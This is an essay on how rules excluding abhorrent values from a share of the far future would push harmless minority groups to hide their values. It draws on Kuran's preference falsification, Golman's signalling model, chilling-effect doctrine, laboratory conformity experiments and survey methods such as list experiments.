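# How Rules That Exclude Unacceptable Values Lead Honest Groups to Hide What They Value

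## Exclusion rules, hidden values and the long reflection

Several philosophers who write about the far future expect people with rival moral views to share it, with different views shaping life in different places. An exclusion rule limits this sharing by denying a group resources, or a voice in the deliberation beforehand, because of its values. The obvious targets are values that nearly everyone finds abhorrent, but such a rule may also change what harmless groups say about themselves. The economist Timur Kuran, who studied people who publicly support what they privately dislike, offers one explanation.

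In an invented case, a few thousand people believe that the best life is one of unbroken contentment, without ambition, struggle or unfinished projects. They want to use their share of the future to live that way, and they would force it on nobody. Most of their neighbours find the idea repellent, and some suspect them of planning to drug people into docility. Every group must declare its values before a panel allots the shares, and a rule bars any group that aims to destroy other people's capacity to choose. The rule doesn't bar the contentment group, but the group can't be sure that the panel will apply it correctly, and it would lose everything if the panel made a mistake. So it declares instead that it values family, art and the growth of knowledge, and the panel grants its request for some pleasant planets.

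In this case, the forbidden value, which the rule's drafters want to catch, is destroying other people's capacity to choose. The love of contentment is a dissenting value. It is unpopular and easy to mistake for the forbidden value, but the rule, correctly applied, permits it.

### Preference falsification and its neighbours

The contentment group did what Kuran (1989) called "preference falsification" in *Sparks and prairie fires*, a paper on why revolutions take the world by surprise. The term means conveying a preference that differs from the one a person privately holds, which Kuran defined as the position the person would take in a secret ballot. In his 1995 book, *Private Truths, Public Lies*, he defined it instead as what the person would express in the absence of social pressures. Lomasky, reviewing the book, found that wording somewhat defective, because people also disguise what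 they want in order to amuse, to seem bold or to spare a listener, with nobody pressing them. This objection matters little here, because the pressure on the contentment group is easy to identify. Lomasky's other objection, that a person's private preferences can themselves be ambiguous, is harder to set aside. It must apply even more to a few thousand people, who may disagree about what contentment involves. Kuran wrote about individuals, and his idea applies most safely to groups whose members agree both on the value and on hiding it.

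Leaving the form blank would have been self-censorship, because the group would have withheld its view without pretending to hold another. A doctor who tactfully hides a bad prognosis from a dying patient conceals a fact rather than a preference of her own, so Kuran does not count this as preference falsification. The guest in Lomasky's example who tells his boss that he is enjoying a dreadful dinner party does misstate a preference, even though he is being polite. Strategic voting is not preference falsification. A voter who marks her ballot for another candidate because her favourite cannot win is responding to the odds, since she votes in private and nobody can reward or punish her for her choice. Similarly, a group might overstate how much it values a planet to get a better price. This also makes the record of its values less accurate, but the exclusion rule does not cause it.

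People's actions can also hide what they value. Kuran (1990), in *Private and Public Preferences*, gave the example of a man who joins a riot against the government. His choice shows that he would rather riot than not, but he may not want a change of government and may join only because he thinks it is dangerous to stay out. Similarly, the contentment group could endow a few museums because it fears exclusion, even if it doesn't value museums.

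Kuran defines private opinion as the distribution of preferences that people actually hold, and public opinion as the distribution they express to others. In everyday speech people use "public opinion" for both, which hides the gap between them. Iran is one of his main examples. In September 1977, sixteen months before the monarchy fell, a CIA study described the country as an island of stability, and the following spring Khomeini was telling close associates that the Shah would survive. Kuran argues that people who had come to dislike the government kept quiet about it as long as the opposition looked weak. The failure to foresee the revolution fits that explanation but doesn't prove it, since some Iranians may have changed their minds late. Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification* points out that anyone who plans by public opinion can similarly end up serving a demand that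 hardly anyone privately has.

### The long reflection

The contentment group's lie would matter most in a setting where people were trying to learn what is worth wanting. The philosopher William MacAskill has proposed such a setting, which he calls the long reflection. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) gathers the interviews in which he described it. Humanity would first reduce the risk of extinction to almost nothing. It would then hold off from settling the stars, or from building civilisation in any one direction, and spend a very long time working out what is of value. In one interview he imagines perhaps ten billion people debating for 10,000 years, and in another he suggests perhaps a million years. He argues that people have been confident and badly wrong about ethics before. Aristotle thought as hard about ethics as anyone and still justified slavery, so people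 today are probably making mistakes just as large. MacAskill thinks humanity would lose almost nothing by waiting, given a future of billions of years.

The philosopher Toby Ord gives the long reflection a central place in *The Precipice* (2020). He places it after the present age of danger, which he dates from 1945. He estimates a one in six chance of an existential catastrophe this century, meaning extinction or an irreversible collapse or dystopia.

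MacAskill hopes the reflection will end in a goal that people with different values can all support. If some disagreements prove impossible to resolve, he would compromise by giving part of civilisation to art and ordinary flourishing and other parts to values such as pure bliss. The contentment group would do fairly well under this compromise, but only if others knew the group existed. MacAskill also considered dividing the universe among everyone alive at the start and letting them trade afterwards. He expected this to turn out fairly well, though he worried that many people would miss the correct moral view, if there is one. In the same conversation, his interviewer briefly mentioned that humanity might rule some things impermissible before the reflection began. This is an undeveloped exclusion rule, and MacAskill's reply did not address it.

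Critics doubt that a long reflection is feasible. *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, a sceptical essay, argues that ending the danger of nuclear war might require a world government, but whether to have one is the kind of irreversible choice that the reflection was supposed to examine first. The essay adds that anyone who expected to gain by reaching the galaxy first would have reason to break the truce, and that only authoritarian institutions could stop them. There may also be no single answer to find. Lukas Gloor, whom MichaelA quotes, doubts how much the prospect of reflection is worth, since a future controlled by careful altruists has already avoided most of the ways things go wrong.

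These doubts weaken the case for a 10,000-year pause more than they weaken the worry about hidden values. That worry would also apply to a panel that spent six months hearing from groups before dividing anything.

### Moral trade, and why anyone would exclude a value from it

Groups that share the future can trade with one another instead of each keeping to its own part. In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) described trades that are possible because people hold different moral views. In his main example, Victoria is a vegetarian who cares about animals, while Paul cares about global poverty and thinks that animals do not matter morally. Victoria agrees to give 1 percent of her income to fight poverty, Paul gives up meat in return, and both think the world is better as a result. Even opponents can trade. For example, two colleagues who are about to give $1,000 each to rival campaigns over gun control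 realize that their gifts would cancel out, so they give the $2,000 to Oxfam instead.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) applies moral trade to the division of galaxies. If most people want a recognisably human utopia and a minority wants the greatest possible sum of wellbeing, the majority could take the Milky Way and the minority every other reachable galaxy, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. Pelc (2025), which offers some evidence on how people respond to such bargains, concluded that moral trade holds promise for polarized societies but that the design of the exchange matters.

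All these bargains start with someone saying what she cares about. If Victoria had hidden her concern for animals, Paul would have had nothing to offer her. The contentment group might be as happy near a dim star as a bright one, and could trade its pleasant planets for a much larger territory that nobody else wants. But it has claimed to love art and gardens, so it can hardly propose the deal without revealing what it actually values.

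Better enforcement would not remove the problem. Ord distinguishes trusting the other party to keep its side of a deal from trusting that it would not have done the same thing anyway. Forethought expects that superintelligence could make contracts iron-clad, which would prevent broken promises. But Ord thinks contract law can't help with the question of what Paul would have eaten without the deal, and judging that requires some knowledge of what Paul really values.

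The harm that threats can do is a strong reason to keep people who make them out of negotiations. In Forethought's example, Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, so Alice threatens to mistreat a great many of them unless Bob gives her resources. Whether he gives in or refuses, Bob will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed. If bad outcomes weigh more heavily than good ones, even a small fraction of resources spent on carrying out threats could wipe out most of the future's value.

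However, it is a poor reason to screen values. Alice is dangerous because of her conduct. She is merely indifferent to animals, as Paul is, so a panel that inspected her values would find nothing unusual.

Forethought does not discuss cruelty as a goal. A group that wants suffering for its own sake would spend its share on producing victims, who would have no part in any bargain. Others could pay the group to refrain, but Ord saw a problem with such payments. Someone who thinks animals are worthless might start eating meat in the hope of being paid to stop. Paying cruel groups to refrain would likewise reward groups that only pretend to be cruel. The best argument for an exclusion rule is that it removes this reward by refusing a share to any group that professes cruelty.

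The difficulty with an exclusion rule is who applies it. Forethought warns that a majority could ban things it values little but a minority values highly. A group with an unusual view of the good therefore has reason to fear that a rule against cruelty will gradually expand to ban what the group values.

### Honest groups and impostors

An impostor is a group that hides a forbidden value. It may give the panel the same bland declaration as the contentment group, but once admitted it will start looking for victims, while the contentment group will keep the agreement. An "honest group" here means one that would keep its word if admitted, even if it hid a dissenting value to get in. This stretches the ordinary meaning of "honest", since such a group lied on the form. If the agreement holds groups to the purposes they declared, keeping it may oblige honest groups to go on funding museums they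 do not care for.

Impostors are the reason for having an exclusion rule, and anyone who enforces one naturally worries about them. It is easier to overlook honest groups hiding their values, because this produces no victims or scandal, but there is an argument that it still does harm.

1. The rule creates a motive to hide. A group with a dissenting value that fears a mistaken verdict risks its whole share by being candid. Against that it must set the discomfort of pretending, which Kuran's model weighs against the rewards of a good reputation, and the chance that someone finds it out.
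2. Hiding falsifies the count. The panel records one more group that loves art and one fewer that loves contentment, so public opinion moves away from private opinion.
3. Hiding removes arguments. A group cannot defend in public a value that it denies holding, and it may misstate its beliefs as well to make the pretence convincing.
4. Reflection needs both the count and the arguments. People looking for a goal that all can share need to hear the case for each candidate, and people settling for a compromise need to know who wants what.

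Kuran argued for something close to the first three steps, but he was writing about citizens and governments. Applying them to groups that seek a share of the long-term future is an inference, and so is the claim that the rule would therefore damage the inquiry it was meant to protect.

This sequence of effects can fail at several points. Groups that trust the panel have little reason to hide their values from it. If only a few groups conceal their values, the count will barely change. A philosopher with no share at stake might defend the life of contentment, so that someone still makes the argument even though the groups most likely to make it stay silent.

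Concealment may become harder to undo over time. Forethought observes that outward conformity often changes what people eventually believe. Its example is the Mormon Church, which prohibited plural marriage in 1890 under pressure from the US federal government. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. The Church changed its rule openly, so the example is more about pressure than secrecy. But a group that spent generations pretending to love art might likewise come to love it, and a later inquiry would then find no hidden value to recover.

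## Predicting which groups will hide their values

The contentment group hid its values because it feared a mistaken verdict more than it disliked pretending. Another group in the same position might find pretending unbearable, or trust the panel. Anyone drafting an exclusion rule needs at least a rough idea of how many groups would hide their values, and Kuran's theory of why individuals hide their preferences is a reasonable place to start.

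### Kuran's model

Economists use "utility" for how well an outcome satisfies somebody, and Kuran thinks that people who state a preference in public weigh three kinds of it. Rasmusen (1996), in *Review of Timur Kuran, Private Truths, Public Lies*, illustrates them with a scale of positions from 0 to 100. Suppose a woman wants her society to settle on 30. Her intrinsic utility depends on what society decides, so it is highest if the decision is 30. Her expressive utility is the satisfaction of saying what she really wants, and Kuran assumes that this also peaks at 30. Her reputational utility depends on how other people treat her because of what she says, and in this example it peaks at 70. She announces the position that makes the sum of the three as large as possible:

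total utility = intrinsic utility + reputational utility + expressive utility

If she cares little about her reputation, she will say 30. If she can't affect the decision and doesn't much mind pretending, she will say 70. More likely she will say something in between.

In a large society a single declaration hardly affects the decision, so her intrinsic utility will be much the same whatever she says, and she is left to choose between reputation and self-expression. The contentment group has a similar choice, except that candour puts its share at risk. One can therefore replace the reputational term with the expected loss of eligibility, which is the probability that the panel would wrongly exclude the group if it avowed its value, multiplied by what the share is worth to it. Against this the group sets the cost of hiding, which includes the lost expressive utility and the expense of keeping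 up appearances, such as endowing museums. It hides if

probability of wrongful exclusion × worth of the share > cost of hiding

This version is an inference from Kuran's theory, which doesn't fit perfectly here. Duffy and Lafky (2018) point out in *Living a Lie* that Kuran had in mind people who dislike pretending but do it to fit in with what most others want, or seem to want. A group that deceives a panel may well dislike doing so too, but it is trying to satisfy an official body, and it conforms to the majority only to the extent that the panel enforces the majority's view.

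Rasmusen thinks Kuran takes too much for granted about expressive utility. Many people have no wish to express themselves, he argues, and others want to stand out, so if everyone around them favours 30, they may prefer to shout "100". He also complains that Kuran never properly explains why people care about one another's preferences. Under an exclusion rule, part of the answer is that the panel has instructions to care. But the complaint about expressive utility does affect the prediction. If a group's leaders feel no discomfort about saying what they don't believe, the group may lose almost nothing by hiding its values, and it will hide them at the slightest risk.

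### An example with 1,000 groups

Suppose 1,000 groups apply for shares: 100 hold a dissenting value, 20 hold a forbidden one and 880 hold neither. A share is worth 1 to every group. The burden of hiding varies evenly from 0 to 1, so it is below 0.1 for a tenth of the dissenters and below 0.5 for half of them. Any group that hides its value gets its share.

If a dissenter admits its value, the panel will wrongly exclude it with probability 0.2 + 0.6h, where h is the fraction of dissenters who hide their values. The probability rises with h because the panel is more suspicious of a value that few groups admit to holding. These numbers are invented.

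At first nobody hides, so the risk is 0.2. Twenty dissenters have a cost of hiding below 0.2, and they hide. The risk for an avowed dissenter is now 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.2, or 0.32, and another 12 groups find that hiding pays. The total of 32 pushes the risk up to about 0.39, which brings the number of hiders to 39, and then to 44. Each increase is 0.6 times the one before, so the process slows down. It settles when the fraction hiding equals the risk:

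h = 0.2 + 0.6h, which gives h = 0.5

By then 50 dissenters are hiding and 50 are speaking, and the panel wrongly excludes 25 of the 50 who speak. All 20 groups with a forbidden value hide too, because they face certain exclusion if they admit to it. So the panel admits every group that the drafters wanted to keep out and excludes only groups that the rule permits. Of the 950 declarations of ordinary values it has on file, 880 are true, 50 come from harmless dissenters and 20 come from groups with a forbidden value.

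Most of this hiding is a response to other groups' hiding. If the risk had stayed at 0.2, only 20 dissenters would have hidden, and the panel would have wrongly excluded 16 of the other 80. The outcome is also very sensitive to how much the risk rises as dissenters fall silent:

| Increase in risk if all dissenters hide | Dissenters who hide | Dissenters who speak | Speakers wrongly excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
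| 0 | 20 | 80 | 16 |
| 0.6 | 50 | 50 | 25 |
| 0.7 | 67 | 33 | 22 |
| 0.8 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

With 0.8 in place of 0.6, the fraction of dissenters who hide equals the risk only when both are 1, so every dissenter hides. The panel then wrongly excludes no one, because no open dissenters are left to exclude. If it judged the rule by counting its own mistakes, it would think the rule was working perfectly.

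Kuran describes this kind of interdependence with thresholds. A group's threshold is the share of other dissenters who must speak openly before it will. In the version with 0.6, a group that loses 0.35 by hiding will speak only if more than three quarters of the others do, while a group that loses 0.65 needs only a little over a quarter. Groups that lose more than 0.8 speak even if they are alone, and groups that lose less than 0.2 hide even if everyone else is candid. Each group that switches between hiding and speaking changes the risk for the rest, so a small disturbance can sometimes suddenly reverse public opinion.

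### What the example assumes

The most important assumption is that hiding always succeeds. Suppose instead that the panel detects one false declaration in ten and excludes the group that made it. A dissenter then hides only if its burden from hiding is less than the risk of speaking minus 0.1. This fairly weak detection halves the fraction hiding, which settles at 0.25.

But the dissenters as a whole are slightly worse off. The panel catches two or three of the 25 who hide and wrongly excludes about 26 of the 75 who speak, so roughly 29 lose their shares, compared with 25 before. About 16 of the 20 forbidden groups still get in.

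If the panel could detect one false declaration in five, no dissenter would hide its values. The panel would wrongly exclude 20 dissenters and admit about 13 forbidden groups. This apparent improvement assumes that the panel never accuses a truthful group of lying. If it wrongly flagged 2 percent of the 880 groups with ordinary values, another 18 harmless groups would lose their shares.

The even spread of costs also makes the outcome look more predictable than it might be. Suppose every dissenter had the same cost of hiding, 0.5. If they all expect one another to speak, the risk is 0.2 and none has a reason to hide. If they all expect one another to hide, the risk is 0.8 and none dares to speak. The same groups under the same rule could all speak or all hide, and a drafter who knew the rule and every group's costs couldn't predict which.

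The example is also generous in assuming that hiding can be as bad for a group as losing its whole share, since a share of the long-term future might be worth vastly more than the discomfort of pretending. If the burden of hiding were instead spread evenly from 0 to 0.5, the number of dissenters hiding would go from 40 to 88 and then to all 100. But a group might have to pretend for many generations, and some groups may see denying their deepest beliefs as a betrayal that no territory could make up for. The example also assumes that groups are willing to gamble at fair odds. A group that dreads losing everything would hide at a lower risk than these figures imply.

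Finally, the example assumes that the panel grows more suspicious as dissenters fall silent. This assumption is not part of the rule, so it needs a justification.

### Why suspicion spreads to permitted values

In *Acceptable Discourse*, Golman (2021) asks why people get so angry about one another's opinions on some subjects but not on others, such as how to butter bread. His answer is that some opinions are evidence about a person's values. For example, one person may oppose affirmative action because he wants his own race to keep its advantages, while another believes in racial equality but thinks the policy creates new unfairness. A listener can't easily tell them apart, so the egalitarian may support the policy in public to avoid looking like a racist.

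Golman builds on Kuran's trade-off between reputation and self-expression. In his model, a speaker's utility is

g(b) + λ × h(q)

Here b is the probability that the audience assigns to the speaker's having good values, once it has heard the opinion. The speaker's confidence in that opinion is q, and λ is the weight of authenticity relative to esteem. Both g and h are increasing functions, so people like to be well thought of and like to say what they are sure of. (This h is a function and has nothing to do with the fraction of dissenters who hide.)

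The audience calculates b with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, and the result depends on who else expresses the same opinion. Suppose the panel thinks that all 20 forbidden groups would falsely claim to value contentment. If all 100 dissenters also say they value it, 20 of the 120 groups saying so are dangerous, or 17 percent. If half the dissenters hide, the figure is 20 out of 70, or 29 percent. If 90 of them hide, it is 20 out of 30, or 67 percent. The panel therefore has more reason to fear the dissenters who still speak, even though they are as harmless as before.

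However, the forbidden groups in the example claim to love art and family, because that is safer than claiming to love contentment. A panel that understood this would treat a claim to love contentment as good evidence of innocence, and making the claim would become less risky. So the example works only if the panel fails to reason this far, or if some forbidden groups do claim to love contentment. A group that plans to sedate its neighbours might do so because it would probably find a love of contentment easier to keep up than a love of opera, and because the claim would give it an excuse for ordering the drugs.

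Golman also finds that one population can support more than one social norm. Everyone may conform, including people who privately disagree, provided that

g(α) − g(0) ≥ λ × (h(1) − h(0))

where α is the fraction of people with good values. The left side is the esteem that a dissenter loses if the audience concludes that only someone with bad values would speak up. The right side is what the most convinced dissenter gains by being sincere. But the same people may instead settle into a more tolerant norm, under which those who are confident of an unpopular opinion express it and the audience can't be sure whether their values or their factual beliefs are responsible.

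This coexistence can arise when people need both good values and a particular factual belief to reach the approved opinion, as with affirmative action. When either is enough, Golman finds only one outcome. For example, a believer might follow a religious practice out of devotion or because he thinks God punishes people who don't. In such cases, other people's conformity puts no extra pressure on him to conform.

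Golman's account suggests that the groups most likely to hide are those whose values the panel associates with a forbidden one, whether or not those values are popular. Most people might find it absurd for a group to want to spend eternity solving chess problems, but a rule against cruelty would give that group little reason to hide. A group whose good character is already well known should also feel freer to speak. Golman's example is a war hero, who can criticise his country's foreign policy more comfortably than a foreign-born resident with the same opinion.

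He also predicts that where some people already dissent openly, the pressure to conform falls as good values become more common. When listeners know that nearly everyone has good values, they attribute an unusual opinion to unusual beliefs rather than bad values. A panel convinced that impostors are common could therefore silence harmless groups without changing the rule.

The suspicion may extend to factual beliefs. The contentment group might believe that ambition makes most people miserable, and a group of would-be sedators would say the same. To be safe, the contentment group may have to deny the belief along with the value. Kuran calls denying such a belief knowledge falsification. To illustrate how people use beliefs to excuse their opinions, Golman cites an experiment by Bursztyn and colleagues. Participants were more willing to give publicly to a campaign for a border wall when others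 could see evidence that the participants thought undocumented immigrants commit crimes. In Golman's theory, such beliefs pick up some of the stigma of the values they help to excuse.

His model is mathematical, with no new data, and it assumes that everyone wants to appear to have the same good values. This assumption is doubtful in a society with deep moral disagreements, but more plausible for groups that all want a favourable verdict from one panel.

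### Vague rules and the chilling effect

Golman explains why the risk of speaking might rise as others fall silent. The example also has a risk of 0.2 when nobody hides, and part of that could come from the wording of the rule. American lawyers have long worried about laws that have a "chilling effect", which Youn (2013) defines as a government action that indirectly deters a speaker from exercising her First Amendment right to free speech. Schauer (1978), in *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment*, analysed the effect in terms of uncertainty. A speaker who knew for certain that the courts would protect her would not worry about a harsh penalty for somebody else's speech. Once she has doubts, the size of the penalty matters to her too.

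Vagueness is one source of doubt. EBSCO's *Chilling effect* explains that a vague rule can deter permitted speech as well as forbidden speech, because people can't tell which is which. The US Supreme Court has often struck down vague rules that would probably have survived if drafted more clearly. The rule in the invented case bars groups that aim to "destroy other people's capacity to choose", and the contentment group can't tell whether that covers a community that brings up its children to want nothing.

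A rule can be clear and still cover too much, like a ban on "any value hostile to human striving". Lawyers call such a rule overbroad. According to Middle Tennessee State University, officials can enforce overbroad laws selectively, against some viewpoints and in favour of others, and speakers grow wary because they might be convicted under a law they did not think applied to them. American courts make an exception to their usual procedure because of this danger. *Chill*, an article in the *Texas Law Review*, describes how a person may challenge an overbroad law even if the government could constitutionally apply it to her, because the law might lead others to keep quiet.

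A group whose entire future depends on one declaration would presumably read the rule with great care and might hire a lawyer, so the rule's exact wording could deter it from speaking openly. Some lawyers doubt that wording has this effect, because ordinary speakers seldom know what the law says. Their objection is fair for someone posting an angry comment online but weaker for such a group.

Penney (2022) also disagrees with the traditional account. He argues that theories based on deterrence are too limited, and that chilling effects are better understood as social conformity, in which people who are unsure how to behave follow social norms. If he is right, a clearer rule would help less than Schauer's analysis suggests. The contentment group might be sure of the panel's verdict and still claim to love art, because every other group on its planet does and would notice if it didn't. The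 calculation would then need to include Kuran's original reputational term after all, as well as the risk to the share.

### A laboratory test

This is hard to test outside a laboratory because researchers usually can't observe what people privately want. Duffy and Lafky (2021), in *Social conformity under evolving private preferences*, avoided this problem by assigning people preferences and paying them to act on those preferences. They recruited 288 undergraduates at the University of California, Irvine, and put them in 24 groups of 12. Each game lasted 20 rounds. In every round, a computer privately told each player whether she was an "X-type" or a "Y-type". All 12 players simultaneously chose X or Y, then learned how many had chosen each letter.

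A player whose choice matched her type earned $9 multiplied by the fraction of the group who had made the same choice. If her choice didn't match her type, the $9 fell to $3 in half the groups, so going along with the others brought little reward. In the other half it fell only to $6.43, which made the pressure to conform much stronger.

All 12 players started as X-types. In each round, one player permanently became a Y-type, either with certainty or with a 75 percent chance, until all had changed. Each group played the game twice, and the researchers paid every player for one randomly chosen round from each game.

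A player who is the only one to choose Y earns 75 cents, which is always less than she would earn by choosing X. But if four players have become Y-types and all choose Y, each earns $9 × 4/12, or $3. Under weak pressure, a player who went back to X would be one of nine choosing it and would earn $3 × 9/12, or $2.25, so she does better to stay with Y. Under strong pressure she would earn $4.82 by going back, and Y-types gain by choosing Y together only once there are six of them. Later in the game the pressure reverses, and the remaining X-types do better to pretend to be Y-types. Duffy and Lafky calculated that this happens once there are nine Y-types under weak pressure and seven under strong pressure. In their 2018 version, the figures were ten and eight.

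The players hid their preferences, and did so more often when hiding paid better. They chose against their own type 9 to 11 percent of the time under weak pressure and 24 to 31 percent of the time under strong pressure. All 12 groups under weak pressure eventually switched to Y, but two of the 12 under strong pressure never did. Those two kept choosing X almost every time for all 40 rounds, even after every player had come to prefer Y, and so earned $6.43 a round when they could have been earning $9.

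Strong pressure also delayed the change. When one player changed type in every round, a quarter of the group was choosing Y after an average of 6 rounds under weak pressure and 10.5 under strong pressure, or 8.6 excluding the group that never switched. But once a quarter of the group had moved, the rest followed in about one round under strong pressure, compared with four under weak pressure. Duffy and Lafky expected players to be slower to choose Y if they weren't sure how many others had changed type, but found no sign of this beyond the delay caused by the types themselves changing more slowly.

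These results support the general idea that people weigh their own preferences against the rewards of fitting in, and that what others do affects their choice. They provide little evidence about expressive utility. Hiding a preference cost students money, but the instructions deliberately avoided mentioning lying or preferences, so a student who chose X as a Y-type may not have felt that she was betraying anything. Players also couldn't be thrown out of the game. The experiment makes the feedback in the 1,000-group example more believable, but we can't use it to judge whether 0.6 is close to the right number.

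*Competition between private and expressed opinions in binary choice* (Kamińska, Nowak and colleagues, 2026) casts some doubt on how much one group could achieve by stating its values openly. The paper simulates people who hold one opinion privately and may express another. A simulated person who is saying what she thinks conforms only if everyone in a small sample of her neighbours disagrees with her. Someone who is already hiding her opinion may speak up as soon as a single person in the sample expresses it.

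The researchers base that rule on work in social psychology and assume it in their model. In several of Duffy and Lafky's groups, one or two players chose Y early and then went back to X for several rounds, so a lone ally was not always enough. But those players were responding to the whole group's choices, and a group hiding its values might pay more attention to one candid neighbour than to a total.

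### Whom the test removes

In the 1,000-group example, the dissenters who speak are those with the highest costs of hiding. Some may be bad at pretending, but others will particularly hate to lie. The panel excludes half of the dissenters who speak and none of those who hide. The average cost of hiding is 0.75 among the dissenters it excludes and 0.25 among those who hide.

In the 1860s, the philosopher Henry Sidgwick held a fellowship at Trinity College, Cambridge, that required him to declare that he belonged to the Church of England. He came to doubt the Church's doctrines, and in 1869 he resigned the fellowship. He discussed the general problem in a pamphlet called "The Ethics of Conformity and Subscription", where "subscription" means formally assenting to a creed. A colleague with the same doubts could have kept his fellowship by continuing to assent. Sidgwick's resignation was rather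 good evidence that he would keep a promise when it was inconvenient.

A panel dividing up the future needs groups that will keep the agreement. If groups that refuse to lie on the form are more likely to keep their word later, the rule will tend to exclude some of the most reliable applicants. Sidgwick's case shows that this can happen, though not how often. The fellows who stayed at Cambridge weren't necessarily unprincipled. Some believed the creed, and others may have sincerely thought that the wording left them room for doubt. A group that lies to a panel it considers unjust isn't necessarily unprincipled either.

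Sidgwick's case also suggests that the example is too optimistic. He left because he concluded that he could no longer meet the condition, not because a panel misjudged him. The groups in the example can speak or hide, but they can't stay away. When half the dissenters are hiding, a group that applies candidly still has an even chance of a share, so it has good reason to apply if doing so brings it no harm. But avowing a hated value in public might expose it to great hostility from its neighbours. If that harm outweighed the value of half a share, a group that also couldn't bring itself to lie would do better not to apply, and the panel would never record it as a wrongful exclusion.

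## Measuring how much is hidden

The panel's files don't show which groups lied to it or which never applied. Estimating how many such groups there are requires comparing what groups declare with what they reveal when they feel safer. Survey researchers have spent about 70 years developing ways to make this comparison for individuals. Their methods can estimate private opinion without exposing anyone, but the methods that protect people best tend to give the least precise estimates.

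Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, argue that a sensitive question distorts a person's answer only when four conditions all hold. She must have in mind somebody who might judge her answer, think that this judge could find it out or guess it, believe that the judge prefers a particular answer, and expect someone to suffer if she doesn't give it. The contentment group's declaration meets all four conditions. Most of the methods below aim to reduce the fear that somebody will find out the answer.

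### Signed and anonymous answers

The simplest method is to ask a random half of the respondents to sign their answers and let the rest answer anonymously. Because the split is random, the two halves should privately hold much the same values, so a large difference between their answers is probably due to the signatures. Suppose 4 percent of 500 signed forms express a love of contentment, compared with 9 percent of 500 unsigned ones. The gap is 5 percentage points, with a standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) of about 1.6 points.

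Researchers have tried many versions of this. Blair and colleagues mention ballot boxes carried to the interview, screens between the interviewer and the respondent, and recorded questions played through headphones. For a study of who took part in riots, Alexandra Scacco linked people to their answers only through a random code. At her home institution she could match the codes to names, but the local authorities could not.

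These precautions don't reduce precision, but they work only on respondents who trust them. Someone who suspects that the form is secretly marked will give the same answer whether or not she signs it, so the researcher will see no gap and may conclude that nobody is hiding anything. Anonymity also can't reveal what a respondent won't admit to herself. And because nobody is accountable for an unsigned form, a few people may fill it in as a joke, which matters a good deal when the value being measured is rare.

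### Declared votes and secret ballots

An election gives people a stronger reason to reveal what they want, because their answer counts. In November 2011, Mississippi voted on an amendment to declare that life begins at conception. A telephone poll of 796 likely voters the day before found that 44 percent planned to oppose it, but 57.6 percent voted against it. Even if the 11 percent who were undecided in the poll had all voted no, the total would have reached only 55 percent. Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro, in *An Empirical Validation Study of Popular Survey Methodologies for Sensitive Questions*, point out that the poll was not similarly wrong about anything else on the ballot.

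The comparison shows how far a population's public opinion differs from its private opinion, but not which people misreported. Concealment is also only one possible cause of a gap. In 1982, Tom Bradley, the black mayor of Los Angeles, narrowly lost the election for governor of California after leading in the final polls. Commentators have since used "Bradley effect" for white voters' supposed reluctance to admit that they will vote against a black candidate. Gamberi, Vivo and colleagues (2022), in *Rationalizing systematic discrepancies between election outcomes and opinion polls*, call the effect somewhat controversial. They note that polls can also fail because pollsters wrongly expect many people to stay at home.

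People also forget. In the first American National Election Study, in 1952, 74 percent of respondents said they had voted, while the official turnout was 63 percent. Some may have been ashamed to admit they hadn't voted, but others may have been remembering an earlier election.

Rosenfeld and her co-authors dealt with the turnout problem by using public records to sample only people who had voted in Mississippi. When interviewers asked directly, the share who said they had voted no was more than 20 percentage points too low in most of the 19 counties studied. This very large gap isn't typical, because the researchers wanted a sensitive case and picked counties where the no vote had been surprisingly high. The response rate was also low, at about 5 percent.

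The greater difficulty for a panel is that nobody has held a secret ballot on whether the best life is one of unbroken contentment. Without an official result, researchers have to find a way of asking that gets honest answers.

### List experiments

In a list experiment, respondents say how many items on a list apply to them, but not which ones. Chance decides whether a respondent gets a short list of harmless items or the same list with the sensitive item added. The average count should be higher for the longer list, and the difference between the two averages is an estimate of the share of people to whom the sensitive item applies:

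estimated share = average count with the item − average count without it

Anyone who answers "two" reveals very little, but the protection fails at the extremes. A person who says every item on the longer list applies to her has admitted to the sensitive one. The estimate also assumes that people count the sensitive item honestly and that adding it doesn't change how they count the others.

Blair and colleagues illustrate the method with Eric Kramon's survey of 1,927 Kenyans after the 2007 election. The list and the direct question gave about the same estimate of how many people had received money from a politician. But the list gave a clearly higher estimate of how many had voted for someone because of the money. So people seem to have been willing to admit taking the money, but less willing to admit that it had influenced their vote.

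The best-known list experiments concern Vladimir Putin. *Is Putin's popularity real?* (Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues, 2017) tested whether Russians who told pollsters they supported him were telling the truth. In January 2015, people who saw a list of three other politicians supported 1.11 of them on average. People whose list also included Putin supported 1.92. The difference implies that 81 percent supported Putin, compared with 86 percent who said so directly. With about 1,600 respondents, a gap of 5 points could easily be due to chance, so the researchers concluded that his popularity was mostly real.

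They repeated the experiment several times in 2020 and 2021, after the state had become more repressive, and got a different result. In March 2021, 63 percent of respondents said directly that they supported Putin, but the estimate from the lists was only 40 or 44 percent. On this evidence alone, about a third of his declared supporters would appear to be pretending.

However, the researchers had also run the experiment with people whom Russians had no obvious reason to lie about. They called these "placebo" lists. Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2023), in *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?*, report that the lists lowered support for these people too:

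| Person on the list | Date | Support when asked directly | Support implied by the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidel Castro | March 2021 | 56% | 34% |
| Leonid Brezhnev | June 2021 | 61% | 39% |
| Pavel Grudinin, a Communist politician | June 2021 | 30% | 18% |
| Alexei Navalny, the opposition leader | March 2021 | 22% | 23% |
| Vladimir Putin | June 2022 | 84% | 63% |
| Fidel Castro | June 2022 | 54% | 40% |

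People probably undercount when a list gets longer, a problem known as artificial deflation. The alternative is that a fifth of Russians were pretending to like Castro, which is hard to believe. The problem also occurs with lists of things other than politicians. In June 2022, the researchers tried lists of statements such as "I am satisfied with my income level", and the estimate was 29 points below the direct answer for Putin and 31 points below for Castro.

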